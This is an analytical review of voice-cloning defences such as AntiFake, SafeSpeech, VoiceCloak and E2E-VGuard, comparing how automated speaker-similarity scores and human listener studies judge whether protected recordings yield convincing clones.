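# Do voice-cloning defences work on people? Automated speaker similarity versus human listeners

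## What is a defence against voice cloning meant to achieve?

A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Clones have legitimate uses, such as giving a personal voice to someone who cannot speak or dubbing an actor into another language. They also let people impersonate someone without consent, and researchers have been developing defences since at least 2020. These defences alter either the recordings people publish or the cloning models themselves, so that the clone has a different voice. Researchers usually measure success with software that compares voices. But much of the harm comes from clones that deceive people, and the software's results may not match what human listeners hear. The criterion for success depends on how cloning works and whom the clones deceive.

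### From a few seconds of speech to a clone

Many current systems are zero-shot: they can clone a voice that was not in their training data from a short sample. Three seconds of audio is enough for recent models, according to *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025). *AntiFake* (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023), which introduced a defence of the same name, describes the process roughly as follows.

1. The attacker supplies a recording of the victim. Software brings it to a standard sampling rate and loudness, trims the silences and converts it into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency from moment to moment.
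2. An encoder, which is a neural network that tells speakers apart, cuts the chart into segments, computes a list of numbers for each and combines them into one speaker embedding. A good encoder gives nearly the same embedding for one person whatever that person says, and clearly different ones for different people.
3. The attacker types a new text, which the system turns into a representation of speech sounds.
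4. A generative model takes the text and the embedding together and produces audio.

The words come from the text and the voice comes from the embedding, so the clone can say things unlike anything the victim has ever said.

Some systems have no separate embedding. *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer families, diffusion models and language models that work on compressed audio codes, which handle the speaker's identity as part of the generation process. This kind of language model uses the sample as a voice prompt. It turns the sample into speech tokens, which are short units of coded sound, and generates more tokens in the same voice, much as a text model continues a paragraph. A defence that works by shifting an embedding may have no single list of numbers to shift in these systems.

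### The recording or the model

One kind of defence alters a recording before it is published. The speaker runs the audio of a video or podcast through software that adds a protective perturbation, a small computed change, and publishes the result instead of the original. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark for voice cloning, likens the procedure to vaccination. Ning Zhang, an inventor of one such tool, AntiFake, told a conference that it distorts the signal "just enough that it still sounds right to human listeners", according to Scientific American's *How To Keep AI From Stealing the Sound of Your Voice*.

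AntiFake adjusts its perturbation in rounds, each time checking how far the embedding has moved and changing the perturbation to move it further, with a penalty for changes that people would notice. One version pushes the embedding away from the speaker's own until it passes a set distance. The other pulls it towards the embedding of another real person, which tends to give a more natural clone but leaves fewer possible solutions. Since the speaker cannot know which cloning system an attacker will use, Yu and colleagues optimise the perturbation against four different encoders at once, on the hypothesis that a change large enough to mislead all four will also mislead an unknown one. They also give extra weight to the segments whose embeddings have moved least, because otherwise large changes in a few segments could offset small changes in others that still identify the speaker.

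Other perturbations are meant to defend against an attacker who trains or fine-tunes a model on the victim's speech. *RVCBench* describes one of them, Pivotal Objective Perturbation, as adding noise so that a model trained on the protected data produces poor speech or the wrong voice. Any perturbation also has to survive processing of the audio before it is cloned. Pal and colleagues note that many perturbations withstand ordinary compression and resampling, but that recent purification tools, which clean audio with a neural network, can remove them and leave the speaker's voice intact.

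The other place for a defence is the cloning model itself. Speaker unlearning changes the model so that it can no longer reproduce chosen people's voices. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* claims to be the first work on this problem for zero-shot systems. Given a sample from a "forgotten" speaker, its retrained model produces speech in a random voice, but it still clones everyone else. Because retraining takes a lot of computation and earlier methods covered only speakers in the training data, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, leave the model's weights unchanged. Their method, TruS, steers the internal activations that carry speaker identity during generation, and is meant to preserve rhythm and emotion. They report that it also works for people who were not in the training data.

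The practical difference between perturbation and unlearning is who has to act. Speakers can perturb recordings before publishing them without anyone's permission, but their earlier recordings stay online unprotected. Unlearning also covers old recordings, but only in models whose operators apply it, and an attacker may use another model. There is some reason to doubt that all operators will apply it. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites a March 2025 Consumer Reports assessment in which four of six popular cloning products required only a ticked box as proof of the right to clone a voice.

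### Whom the clones deceive

Yu and colleagues list four motives for an attacker. The first is financial fraud, in which the clone poses as an executive, a bank official or a relative. They cite a 2019 case that brought in $243,000. The second is to obtain secrets or get someone to do something unsafe, for instance by asking for a password in a supervisor's voice. They add that during the Covid-19 pandemic, attackers used fake speech to apply for remote jobs with access to company data. The third is to make a well-known person appear to voice hate speech or false information. These three motives all require the clone to convince people, while the fourth, getting past a voice login, targets a machine.

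Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports, based on two unnamed sources, that thieves took €95 million from Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, by deceiving its chairman, Paolo Molesini. The bank declined to comment. In February 2026 Molesini received what looked like a WhatsApp message from Intesa's chief executive asking for urgent help with a transaction abroad. A caller who seemed to be a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction by phone. According to the sources, the callers had used AI to replicate the lawyer's voice. Molesini had his finance department send the money, and about €36 million was still missing in September.

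Most such frauds are far smaller. Arshad recounts how Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, wired $5,400 to Mexico after a caller played her what seemed to be her kidnapped daughter crying for help. The daughter was at work. The evidence that the voice was cloned is mainly the mother's certainty that she knew it. Her certainty is weak evidence that the caller used cloning, but rather strong evidence that a voice that sounds familiar can persuade people.

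Real attacks on voice login are less well documented. The 2023 break-in that AntiFake cites as a real attack is probably the one in Vice's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, which was a test by the reporter, Joseph Cox, on his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. Cox recorded about five minutes of speech, uploaded it to the cloning service ElevenLabs, and played the clone over the phone when the bank asked for the phrase "my voice is my password". The system also required a date of birth, and it rejected the clone several times before some adjustments made the rhythm more natural. The test showed that a cloned voice can get past the bank's check, but Lloyds told Cox that it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers.

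The same voice clone can fool both people and automated voice checks. Joanna Stern, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, made one that fooled family members and passed a bank's voice check, according to a short machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Deepfake Clone Successfully Bypasses Bank Security and Deceives Family* (2023).

A defence that stops a cloned voice from fooling a bank's verifier, the software that accepts or rejects a claimed identity, may not stop it from fooling a person at home. The reported call to Molesini involved no verifier. Perturbing the lawyer's public recordings would have helped only if it had made the voice on the phone sound wrong to Molesini. It would have done nothing if the thieves had recorded the lawyer themselves, a case that Yu and colleagues exclude by assuming that attackers collect their samples from public sources.

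### The three aims in symbols

AntiFake is useful here because its authors wrote down what they wanted separately for people and for machines. Call the original recording x and the perturbation δ, so that the protected recording is x + δ. G(t, x) is the clone that a generative model G makes from the recording x and a text t. H stands for human perception, so H(x) is the speaker whom a person hears in x, and SV(x) is the verdict of a speaker verifier on x. Yu and colleagues then impose three conditions:

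- H(x) ≈ H(x + δ): to people, the protected recording still sounds like its owner.
- H(G(t, x)) ≠ H(G(t, x + δ)): people hear a different speaker in the clone once the recording has protection.
- SV(G(t, x)) ≠ SV(G(t, x + δ)): the verifier reaches a different verdict on the clone too.

The second and third conditions compare a clone made from the original recording with one made from the protected recording, but neither compares a clone with the owner directly. They show that the protected clone no longer sounds like the owner only if the unprotected clone did, and cloning systems often fail to produce a good likeness. To address this, the team generated 60,000 synthetic samples and tested the defence on those that got past a verifier and also resembled the victim to the ear. A study that skips this step may credit the defence with the cloning system's own failures.

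What the software actually maximises is something else again:

D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − α · M(δ)

Here g is the encoder, D the distance between two embeddings, M an estimate of how noticeable the perturbation is, and α a number that sets the balance between protection and sound quality. H does not appear because nobody has a formula for what people hear, so the embedding distance stands in for it. This leaves a gap, since, in the paper's words, "no computational model perfectly models auditory perception". To narrow it, the method has the user listen to five candidate target speakers and rate from 1 to 5 how different each sounds from the user's own voice. The software weighs these ratings against the embedding distances to choose a target. Afterwards the user hears a clone made from the protected recording and can send the recording back for another round. The second condition is therefore tested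 on a human listener, but only on the owner of the voice.

Later work has not always included that condition. In *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), the goal is for a verifier to reject any speech cloned from the protected recording when comparing it with a genuine sample of the victim's speech, while the perturbation stays unobtrusive enough to keep the protected recording intelligible and usable. This is more concrete than AntiFake's third condition because it specifies what the verifier compares the clone with. But it covers people only as listeners to the protected recording, and leaves out the person who hears the clone over the phone.

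Researchers also disagree about what a defence should disrupt. Of the ten defences that Pal and colleagues tabulate, six target the speaker embedding or a similar representation, and two target the accuracy of verifiers. The remaining two, SafeSpeech and E2E-VGuard, target the voice together with the quality or intelligibility of the clone. This is a reasonable aim, because a clone that nobody can understand is of little use to a fraudster. AntiFake instead aims for a clone that speaks fluently in someone else's voice. Yu and colleagues deliberately limit how far the embedding moves, because an attacker whose clone collapsed into silence or whistling would realise that something was wrong with the sample.

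### Three recordings and two judgements

Any claim that a defence works is a claim about one of three recordings, and it is easy to lose track of which.

| Recording | In symbols | Who or what receives it | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | x | The speaker, who keeps it private | Nothing; it is the reference |
| Protected recording | x + δ | The ordinary audience, and the attacker's software | It sounds like its owner, and sounds good |
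| Clone | G(t, x + δ) | The person or the verifier whom the attacker wants to deceive | It does not pass for the owner |

The middle row does not apply to unlearning, because the speaker publishes the original recording and the model is changed instead. The burden falls on the model's other customers, who still need it to clone voices with permission as well as it did before.

The table involves two separate judgements. The first is whose voice the clone has, which either a listener or a verifier can judge. The second is how good the protected recording sounds, which matters to the speaker and the audience but gives no information about the clone. AntiFake's first condition, H(x) ≈ H(x + δ), covers only part of the second judgement. A recording with a steady hiss behind it still sounds like its owner and would satisfy the condition, so the penalty M has to keep the hiss down. A defence can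 also succeed completely on one judgement and fail completely on the other. Yu and colleagues remark that loud noise over the whole recording could protect the speaker perfectly but would leave nothing worth publishing. A perturbation too faint to hear, on the other hand, may leave the clone just as convincing as before.

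## How is protection scored by machine?

Software can test whether a clone has a particular speaker's voice by comparing it with a genuine recording. It computes a speaker embedding for each, then checks whether the cosine similarity between the two embeddings reaches a threshold. Researchers count the clones that score below the threshold as successes for the defence. Their choices at each step vary so much that the same success rate in two papers may reflect quite different levels of protection.

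### From two recordings to a success rate

The four encoders that Yu and colleagues attacked with AntiFake produce embeddings of between 128 and 1,024 numbers. If a is the embedding of the genuine recording and b that of the clone, the similarity score is

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' geometric lengths. For example, suppose two embeddings have only two entries each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). The products add up to 24 and each list has length 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every entry of one list doesn't change the score, because the score depends only on direction. Lists at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0.

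The verifier accepts the clone as the owner if s reaches a threshold τ. For N clones,

attack success rate = (number of clones with s ≥ τ) / N

defence success rate = (number of clones with s < τ) / N = 1 − attack success rate

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this method in *SafeSpeech*. Their verifier is ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker-recognition network, and they count a clone as successful when its score exceeds 0.25. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a speech model on recordings of a single audiobook reader. Clones averaged 0.604 when made from unprotected recordings and 0.204 when made from protected ones. Random noise alone lowered the average to 0.472, about a third of that drop, so researchers need a noise control before attributing the whole drop to a defence. *RVCBench* includes one, using noise whose standard deviation equals the limit Zhang and colleagues set on their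 perturbation.

The formula doesn't specify which genuine recording to use. *Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) defines two protection rates that differ only in this choice. The shallow rate is the share of clones that the verifier rejects when it compares them with the protected recording, and the deep rate is the share it rejects when it compares them with the original. The deep rate is the relevant one for impersonation, because a bank enrols the customer's real voice. For clones made with FastPitch, one of the six speech generators tested, an ECAPA-TDNN verifier rejected 100% against the protected recording but only 69% against the original.

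*RVCBench* also gives the cloning model one recording of the speaker and has the verifier compare the clone with a different recording, so the room noise in a particular recording is less likely to inflate the score.

### Setting the threshold

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake with real people. It can accept a stranger or reject the right person, and moving the threshold reduces one error at the expense of the other:

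false acceptance rate(τ) = share of different-speaker pairs with s ≥ τ

false rejection rate(τ) = share of same-speaker pairs with s < τ

The two rates are equal at some threshold, and their value there is called the equal error rate (EER). A lower EER means a better verifier. Researchers often use this threshold. Yu and colleagues did so for two open-source verifiers, using recordings with known speakers, and *Silence-the-Mimic* does so for three. The resulting thresholds vary widely.

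| Source | Verifier | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.25 | Figure cited from the paper that introduced the verifier |
| Feng and colleagues | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.292 | Reported with an EER of 1.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | ERes2Net | 0.395 | Reported with an EER of 0.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | X-Vector | 0.938 | Reported with an EER of 6.8% |
| *Silence-the-Mimic* | ECAPA-TDNN | 0.732 (normalised) | EER point on the VCTK corpus |
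| *Silence-the-Mimic* | Pyannote | 0.647 (normalised) | EER point on the VCTK corpus |
| *Silence-the-Mimic* | TitaNet | 0.751 (normalised) | EER point on the VCTK corpus |

The normalised figures are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the normalisation is the common one, (1 + s)/2, the ECAPA-TDNN threshold of 0.732 corresponds to an ordinary cosine of about 0.46. ECAPA-TDNN then has thresholds of 0.25, 0.29 and 0.46 in three papers. Differences in training and test speech can explain this, but a clone that scores 0.40 would still pass in two of the papers and fail in the third. Scores from different networks are even less comparable. A score of 0.60 would pass comfortably on Feng and colleagues' ECAPA-TDNN and clearly fail on their X-Vector.

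The choice of threshold can determine whether a defence counts as a success, even when the audio is the same. Suppose that protection lowers the mean similarity score of a set of clones from 0.60 to 0.30. If the threshold is 0.25, the typical clone still passes and the defence has failed, but if it is 0.35, the typical clone fails and the defence has succeeded.

The mean also doesn't show how widely the scores vary. If every clone in the example scores 0.30, the defence success rate is 0% at the lower threshold and 100% at the higher one. If half score 0.10 and half score 0.50, the mean is still 0.30, but the success rate is 50% at both thresholds. The success rate therefore can't be calculated from the mean, and the full set of scores is needed to calculate it at other thresholds.

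Some published averages are this close to the threshold. On a second set of voices, Zhang and colleagues report average similarity scores of 0.273 and 0.267 for clones of protected speech from two of their five cloning models. Both scores are above their own threshold of 0.25 and below the 0.292 that Feng and colleagues use. When Zhang and colleagues cleaned the protected recordings with a neural denoiser before cloning, the average was 0.284. They describe the cloned speech as dissimilar to the original, although a clone with that score counts as successful under their threshold.

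Setting the threshold at the EER point gives equal weight to accepting an impostor and rejecting the real speaker. A bank more worried about fraud than about annoying customers would choose a stricter threshold, which would make every defence look better. The EER is also calculated from pairs of real people. An EER of 1% means that about one stranger in a hundred gets through, but a clone is made to sound like the target and may get through more often.

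### Which clones go into the count

In *VoiceCloak*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tested their verifier on undefended clones. At a threshold of 0.25, it accepted 76% of clones of voices from the LibriTTS corpus and 64% of those from VCTK. A defence that did nothing would therefore have had a rejection rate of 24% on LibriTTS and 36% on VCTK.

With the defence in place, acceptance fell to 11% and 20%. For VCTK, that is an 80% rejection rate, or a 69% reduction in the clones that get through. Both figures are correct, but the rejection rate also counts clones that would have failed without the defence.

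Yu and colleagues dealt with the problem by changing the denominator. Their 60,000 clones came from 100 speakers with five recordings each, and from five cloning systems that spoke 24 sentences from every recording. Of the clones that passed a verifier and sounded like the victim, they sampled 600, 200 for each of three verifiers. The 600 are a sample, so they do not mean that only 1% of the clones were any good. The success rate is

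(clones accepted before protection and rejected after it) / (clones accepted before protection)

By this measure, AntiFake stopped at least 98.5% of the clones for every verifier. Unlike a plain rejection rate, the measure covers only attacks that would otherwise have worked, which are the ones that matter to a potential victim.

Choosing clones this way could overstate how well a defence works. Many cloning systems have an element of chance, so a clone that barely passed once might fail on a second attempt even without protection, and that failure would be counted as a success for the defence. AntiFake's own experiments suggest that this effect was small. A weaker perturbation, aimed at only one encoder, had a success rate of 0% against some cloning systems, so new clones made from those recordings evidently passed again.

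*Silence-the-Mimic* reports rejection rates only for clones made from protected recordings, which makes some of the rates hard to interpret. For FreeVC, one of its four cloning models, the rate without protection must be low. A version of AntiFake with a very heavy penalty on audible changes led to rejection of only 3% to 6% of FreeVC clones, and clones of unprotected recordings would hardly be rejected more often. The new method's rates above 94% on FreeVC are therefore mostly due to the method itself. For GPT-SoVITS, another of the four, the rejection rate was at least 47% with every defence tested, and it is unclear how many of those clones would have been rejected without a defence.

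Papers also differ in what they count as a successful defence. Hu and colleagues require the clone to score below 0.25 and to have a predicted quality below 3 on a five-point scale. Adding the quality condition lowers their own result on LibriTTS from 89% of clones rejected to a success rate of 71%. VoiceGuard, an older defence, drops from 84% to 43%. AntiFake aims for fluent speech in someone else's voice, which would count as a failure here. So "defence success rate" may measure different aims in different papers, even if they use the same threshold.

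### Choosing the verifier

Different verifiers can give very different scores to the same clones. Feng and colleagues tested theirs with five verifiers. For the FastPitch clones, the deep protection rate, or the share of clones rejected, was 14% with X-Vector, 69% with ECAPA-TDNN and 100% with ERes2Net. The percentages are all multiples of 1/29, which implies 29 test clones, and all of them imitate a single speaker. A difference of one or two clones is meaningless in a sample this small, but the difference between 4 rejections and 29 is too large to be chance.

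Feng and colleagues attribute the low figure to X-Vector's high EER, because a verifier that is poor at distinguishing speakers will also accept more clones. Their test of different noise levels supports this explanation. Raising the perturbation from its faintest setting to the default increased the ERes2Net rate from 41% to 100% but left the X-Vector rate at 14%.

The choice of verifier can also change which defence ranks first. In *Silence-the-Mimic*'s tests against GPT-SoVITS, the paper's own method beats a short run of AntiFake by 96% to 93% when TitaNet is the verifier, but AntiFake leads by 80% to 69% when Pyannote is used. Each rate is based on 500 recordings from 100 speakers, so the reversal is probably real. A paper that used only one of the two verifiers would not have shown that the ranking depends on the verifier.

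Above all, the verifier should not be the encoder that the defence attacked. The defence software searches for any perturbation that moves the embedding, including changes that affect only that encoder. If the cloning system uses the same encoder, it builds the clone from the shifted embedding, and the clone will tend to show the same shift when that encoder measures it again. The low similarity score then confirms that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the voice has changed in any other respect.

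Yu and colleagues showed how specific such changes can be. They aimed a perturbation at GE2E, the encoder inside the cloning system SV2TTS. It stopped 100% of the SV2TTS clones but only 1.2% of those from YourTTS, which uses an encoder called H/ASP. A perturbation aimed at H/ASP stopped 100% of the YourTTS clones and 0% of the SV2TTS clones. They had to attack all four encoders together to stop at least 97% of the clones from every system, including the commercial service ElevenLabs, whose encoder they could not inspect. These figures are for cloning systems, but the same applies to verifiers, since a perturbation can move one network's embedding a long way while barely moving another's.

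*Silence-the-Mimic* computes its perturbations with the encoders of the cloning models and scores the clones with three other networks. Enkidu's perturbation targets a speaker-verification encoder, so its results on five verifiers are much more informative than a result on one would be. But all five verifiers that Feng and colleagues used were trained on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, so they are not independent tests and may fail in the same ways.

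Commercial speaker-verification services are a useful check because the designers of a defence cannot see inside them. Hu and colleagues submitted clones to the iFlytek and Microsoft Azure services and found lower similarity scores with VoiceCloak than with the rival defences, though a lower score does not necessarily mean the clone was rejected. AntiFake's result on Azure is more direct, because after protection the service rejected every clone it had previously accepted.

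### Two scores for unlearning

Speaker unlearning can also damage the model for everyone else, so work such as *Do Not Mimic My Voice* scores similarity separately for forgotten and retained speakers. Clones of forgotten speakers should score about as low as two unrelated people do, and clones of retained speakers should score as high as they did before unlearning.

Suppose, in another invented example, that both groups start with a mean of 0.65. One method lowers the forgotten speakers to 0.15 and leaves the retained ones at 0.62. A second method also lowers the forgotten speakers to 0.15, but it lowers the retained ones to 0.20. The two methods score the same on forgotten speakers, but the second has also ruined the system's ability to clone the voices it was meant to keep. TruS is also meant for speakers outside the training data, so its forgotten group should include some of them, scored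 separately.

Low similarity to the owner's voice also doesn't show what voice replaced it. If a model is supposed to answer with a random voice, as in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, the natural test is to compare several clones of the same forgotten speaker with one another. High similarity between them would show that the model uses a fixed substitute voice, which could still identify the person it replaced.

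### What the scores measure, and why researchers rely on them

A rejection by an independent verifier is good evidence of protection against one threat, automated voice login, because the verifier in the experiment does the same job as a bank's verifier. The test most closely resembles the attack when it uses a commercial service at the threshold its customers use.

The resemblance is still limited, because a success rate describes single clones and an attacker can make more than one. Joseph Cox's clone failed several times at Lloyds Bank before it passed. If each new clone had a 5% chance of acceptance, independently of the others, at least one of ten would be accepted about 40% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a bank can lock the account after a few, but a 95% defence success rate does not mean a 95% chance of being safe.

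The other motives on Yu and colleagues' list target a person, so the score is only a proxy, and its quality depends on how closely it agrees with what listeners hear.

Researchers prefer machine scores partly because they have no alternative while computing the perturbation. AntiFake runs 1,000 rounds of adjustment on each recording in a little over three minutes, too fast for anyone to listen to a clone after every round. Yu and colleagues call human feedback of this kind impractical.

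The scale of the final comparison also matters. The main experiment in *Silence-the-Mimic* uses 500 recordings, four cloning models and five defence settings, and tests each of the 10,000 resulting clones with three verifiers. *RVCBench* can run 18 cloning models against several defences, and it finds that SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC lower the similarity score most for the majority of those models. It also estimates uncertainty by resampling whole speakers instead of single clips, which is sensible because clones of the same person are not independent tests.

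Cost is a fairly weak reason to use machine scoring instead of human listeners. Zhang and colleagues paid 80 listeners an average of $0.30 each to answer 23 questions in about four minutes, a total of $24. At that rate, ten opinions on each of 10,000 clones would cost around $1,300 and take some 290 hours of listening. The pay was about $4.50 an hour, so a fairer wage would raise the total several times over. That would still be modest for a research project, and a study could manage with far fewer clones.

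The better argument for machine scoring is that the same verifier gives the same audio file the same score in any laboratory, whereas ratings can vary between panels of listeners. To benefit from this, other researchers need the audio, the exact version of the verifier and the score of every clone. They could then apply their own threshold, and the verdict on a defence would no longer depend on whether a paper had chosen 0.25 or 0.35.

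## What have listeners reported about clones made from protected recordings?

Several of the teams that build or attack these defences have also played clones to people. Their tests are small, and listeners were given different tasks: judging how different two speakers sound, which of two clones has the more altered voice, whether the words match a text, or whether two recordings come from one person. Only the last task resembles the decision a potential victim has to make. The results can't be pooled, so it matters what each group of listeners heard and was asked.

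### AntiFake's dissimilarity ratings

AntiFake's results are partly out of date because they concern cloning systems from 2023 and earlier, but the paper has unusually detailed listener ratings. Yu and colleagues asked people to compare clones with the victim's original speech and rate how different the speakers sounded, from 1 (least different) to 5 (most different). Clones averaged 4.85 when AntiFake moved the embedding away from the speaker's own, and 4.88 when it moved the embedding towards someone else's. The team had picked clones that sounded like the victim before protection, so these ratings indicate a large change.

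The averages also limit how many clones can still have sounded like the original speakers. The first group's average rating was only 0.15 points below the maximum, and a rating of 3 is two points below it, so at most 7.5% of the ratings can have been 3 or lower.

A few clones still passed a verifier after protection, but listeners gave them an average dissimilarity rating of 4.76, almost as high as for the rest. Yu and colleagues suggest that these clones were false positives, meaning that the verifier had mistaken a different voice for the enrolled one. If so, the 98.5% success rate slightly understates how well AntiFake prevents clones from deceiving people. A clone that fooled listeners but not the verifier would be more worrying for a potential victim, but the paper gives no separate ratings for the clones that the verifier rejected.

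The paper doesn't report how many people gave the dissimilarity ratings, who they were, or whether they knew which clones came from protected recordings. The 24 participants mentioned in its abstract took part in a separate usability test, in which they tried the software and then transcribed and rated protected recordings. Their questionnaire had no question about whether a clone sounded like the original speaker. The dissimilarity ratings could have come from a large panel or from a few members of the research team, and they would be much less trustworthy in the second case.

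### Rejections and ratings side by side

The most informative ratings come from an experiment in which the team aimed the perturbation at different combinations of the four encoders. For each combination and each cloning system, the paper reports both the share of previously accepted clones that a verifier now rejected and the average dissimilarity rating. Here are six of the nine combinations:

| Encoders attacked | AdaptVC | SV2TTS | YourTTS | TorToiSe | ElevenLabs |
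|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaIN | 99.6% / 4.82 | 20.4% / 2.42 | 0% / 1.63 | 3.2% / 1.42 | 0% / 1.20 |
| GE2E | 4.8% / 1.30 | 100% / 4.88 | 1.2% / 1.10 | 20.6% / 2.78 | 16.8% / 1.25 |
| H/ASP | 5.6% / 1.64 | 0% / 1.20 | 100% / 4.84 | 0% / 1.45 | 13.6% / 2.34 |
| ViT | 3.2% / 1.34 | 1.2% / 1.30 | 0% / 1.48 | 100% / 4.31 | 8.6% / 2.34 |
| AdaIN and GE2E | 100% / 4.21 | 99.8% / 4.33 | 3.6% / 1.74 | 36.8% / 3.21 | 88.6% / 4.11 |
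| All four | 99.4% / 4.80 | 100% / 4.89 | 99.8% / 4.90 | 99.2% / 4.73 | 97.7% / 4.84 |

When the perturbation was aimed at the wrong encoder, the same kind of rating often came out between 1 and 1.7, so listeners evidently did hear the victim's voice in clones when the protection had failed. This suggests that they did not give the 4.85 rating simply because they found all synthetic speech unlike the victim.

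The nine combinations and five systems give 45 pairs of figures, with a correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). In the 20 cases where the verifier rejected a quarter of the clones or fewer, the average rating was never above 2.8. In the 24 cases where it rejected roughly three quarters or more, the average rating was never below 3.7. Only one case falls in between, so the high correlation mostly reflects agreement about whether the protection worked or failed.

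Automated verification and listeners agree less closely on the defences that failed. For ElevenLabs, automated verification rejected 16.8% of clones when the perturbation targeted GE2E and 8.6% when it targeted ViT. But listeners thought the clones from the GE2E perturbation sounded more like the victim, rating them 1.25, almost indistinguishable, against 2.34 for those from the ViT perturbation.

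Listeners can apparently hear differences between defences even when a verifier rejects every clone. The verifier rejected all AdaptVC clones when the perturbation targeted AdaIN and GE2E, and still did when H/ASP was added, but the dissimilarity rating rose from 4.21 to 4.67. Adding the fourth encoder raised the rating to 4.80, although the rejection rate fell to 99.4%.

The overall agreement is limited evidence. The figures are averages over groups of clones, and two measures can agree very well on averages while disagreeing about many individual clones. The team had also kept only clones that passed a verifier and sounded right to a person, which favours agreement. The paper doesn't specify which of its three verifiers produced the rejection rates in this experiment.

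Yu and colleagues also found that when AntiFake pulled the embedding towards a particular target speaker, only 13.6% of the clones sounded like that speaker. However, when the target was of a different gender from the victim, 82.4% of the clones took on the target's gender. This could help protect victims, because few people would mistake a man's voice for their daughter's, but only if the software chooses a target of a different gender.

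### The owner's ear in the choice of a target

AntiFake has the owner of the voice help with that choice by rating five speakers drawn at random from public speech collections, because embedding distance and human hearing can rank the same candidates differently. The software reconciles the two rankings with the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a standard method for decisions with several criteria. It compares the candidates in pairs, first by embedding distance and then by the owner's ratings. Each set of comparisons gives every candidate a priority, and the software combines the two priorities into a final ranking. Suppose the owner gives the most distant candidate by embedding a 2 out of 5 and a slightly closer one a 5. The method would probably choose the second, whereas embedding distance alone would choose the first.

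This is a sensible way to include some human judgement without asking for a thousand ratings. But the owner rates the target's natural voice, and the clone usually doesn't end up with that voice, as the 13.6% figure shows, so that rating is weak evidence of how the clone will sound. The later step, when the owner hears an actual clone and can reject the result, is a better check.

Neither step has been tested much. The victims in the main experiments were speakers from public collections who didn't rate anything, and the researchers chose four targets for each sample, two of the victim's gender and two of the other. The 24 people in the usability test followed AntiFake's instructions, but with recordings the team supplied. Nobody in the study seems to have used the system to protect their own voice. People also rarely hear their own voices as others do, so a mother or a colleague would be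 a more relevant judge of likeness.

### VoiceCloak and the difference between strange and damaged

Hu and colleagues designed VoiceCloak against cloning systems based on diffusion models, which generate speech by gradually removing noise. It aims to change the speaker's identity and spoil the quality of the clone. To change the identity, it pushes the recording's representation towards an average computed from the speech of a randomly chosen speaker of the opposite gender. This approach is based on hearing research that links large perceived differences between voices to gender.

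In a study of VoiceCloak, 50 participants compared clones made from recordings it had protected with clones made from recordings protected by four alternatives: plain random noise and the defences Attack-VC, VoiceGuard and VoicePrivacy. They judged which clone had the more dissimilar timbre, or tone of voice, and which sounded less natural. They could also report hearing no difference.

More listeners chose VoiceCloak than the alternative in all eight comparisons, but the margins varied widely. On timbre, between 34% and 78% chose VoiceCloak. In the closest comparison, 34% chose VoiceCloak, 28% chose the alternative and 38% heard no difference. On naturalness, between 54% and 86% said the clone made from VoiceCloak-protected audio was more damaged.

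All the percentages are even numbers, which suggests that each is based on 50 answers, one per participant. If so, the four timbre results are 17 people against 14, 20 against 13, 28 against 16, and 39 against 7. Only the last is clearly beyond chance, because a split as uneven as 28 to 16 would occur about one time in ten if listeners had no real preference. For naturalness, three of the four differences are clear. Hu and colleagues state that participants consistently rated the clones as more dissimilar in timbre and more unnatural, but the evidence is much better for naturalness than for timbre.

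Listeners may also find it hard to separate whose voice a clone resembles from how good it sounds. Software that predicts quality ratings gave clones of VoiceCloak-protected recordings 2.36 out of 5 on one set of voices, compared with about 3.6 for each of three rival defences. Someone asked which clone has the more different timbre may well pick the one that sounds broken, regardless of whose voice it resembles.

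A comparison between defences also does not show whether the clones sounded like the original speaker. The percentages could have been the same whether participants found every clone a perfect likeness or none of them. A clone of an unprotected recording would have provided a baseline, but none of the comparisons includes one. Listeners did not test the opposite-gender idea on its own either. When the team removed it from the part of the method that changes the speaker representation, verifier acceptance rose from 9% to 20%, but the rationale concerns human hearing, so only human listeners could confirm it.

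### E2E-VGuard and the words of the clone

*E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with SafeSpeech, deals with attackers who train a model on many recordings of the victim. Such attackers need a transcript of each recording and usually get it from speech-recognition software. E2E-VGuard's perturbation changes the voice and makes the software transcribe the wrong words. The cloning model then learns to connect text with the wrong sounds, so its speech comes out garbled.

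The team recruited 36 adult volunteers through an online survey platform. It put two simple sums in the questionnaire to catch people who weren't paying attention, and discarded answers that were suspiciously fast or all identical. For the clones, the volunteers rated audio quality on a scale from 0 to 5 and judged whether the speech matched a written text. The percentages are as follows:

| Training recordings | Answers that the speech matched the text |
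|---|---|
| Unprotected | 100% |
| Protected by AntiFake | 99.1% |
| Protected by a variant of Pivotal Objective Perturbation | 89.8% |
| Protected by E2E-VGuard, moving away from the owner's voice | 50.9% |
| Protected by E2E-VGuard, moving towards another voice | 8.3% |

The 36 listeners each heard three clips per condition, giving 108 answers in each row, so 8.3% is nine positive answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence greatly reduces the probability that deepfake audio will deceive people. However, they inferred this from garbled speech and didn't ask the volunteers whether the clone sounded like the original speaker.

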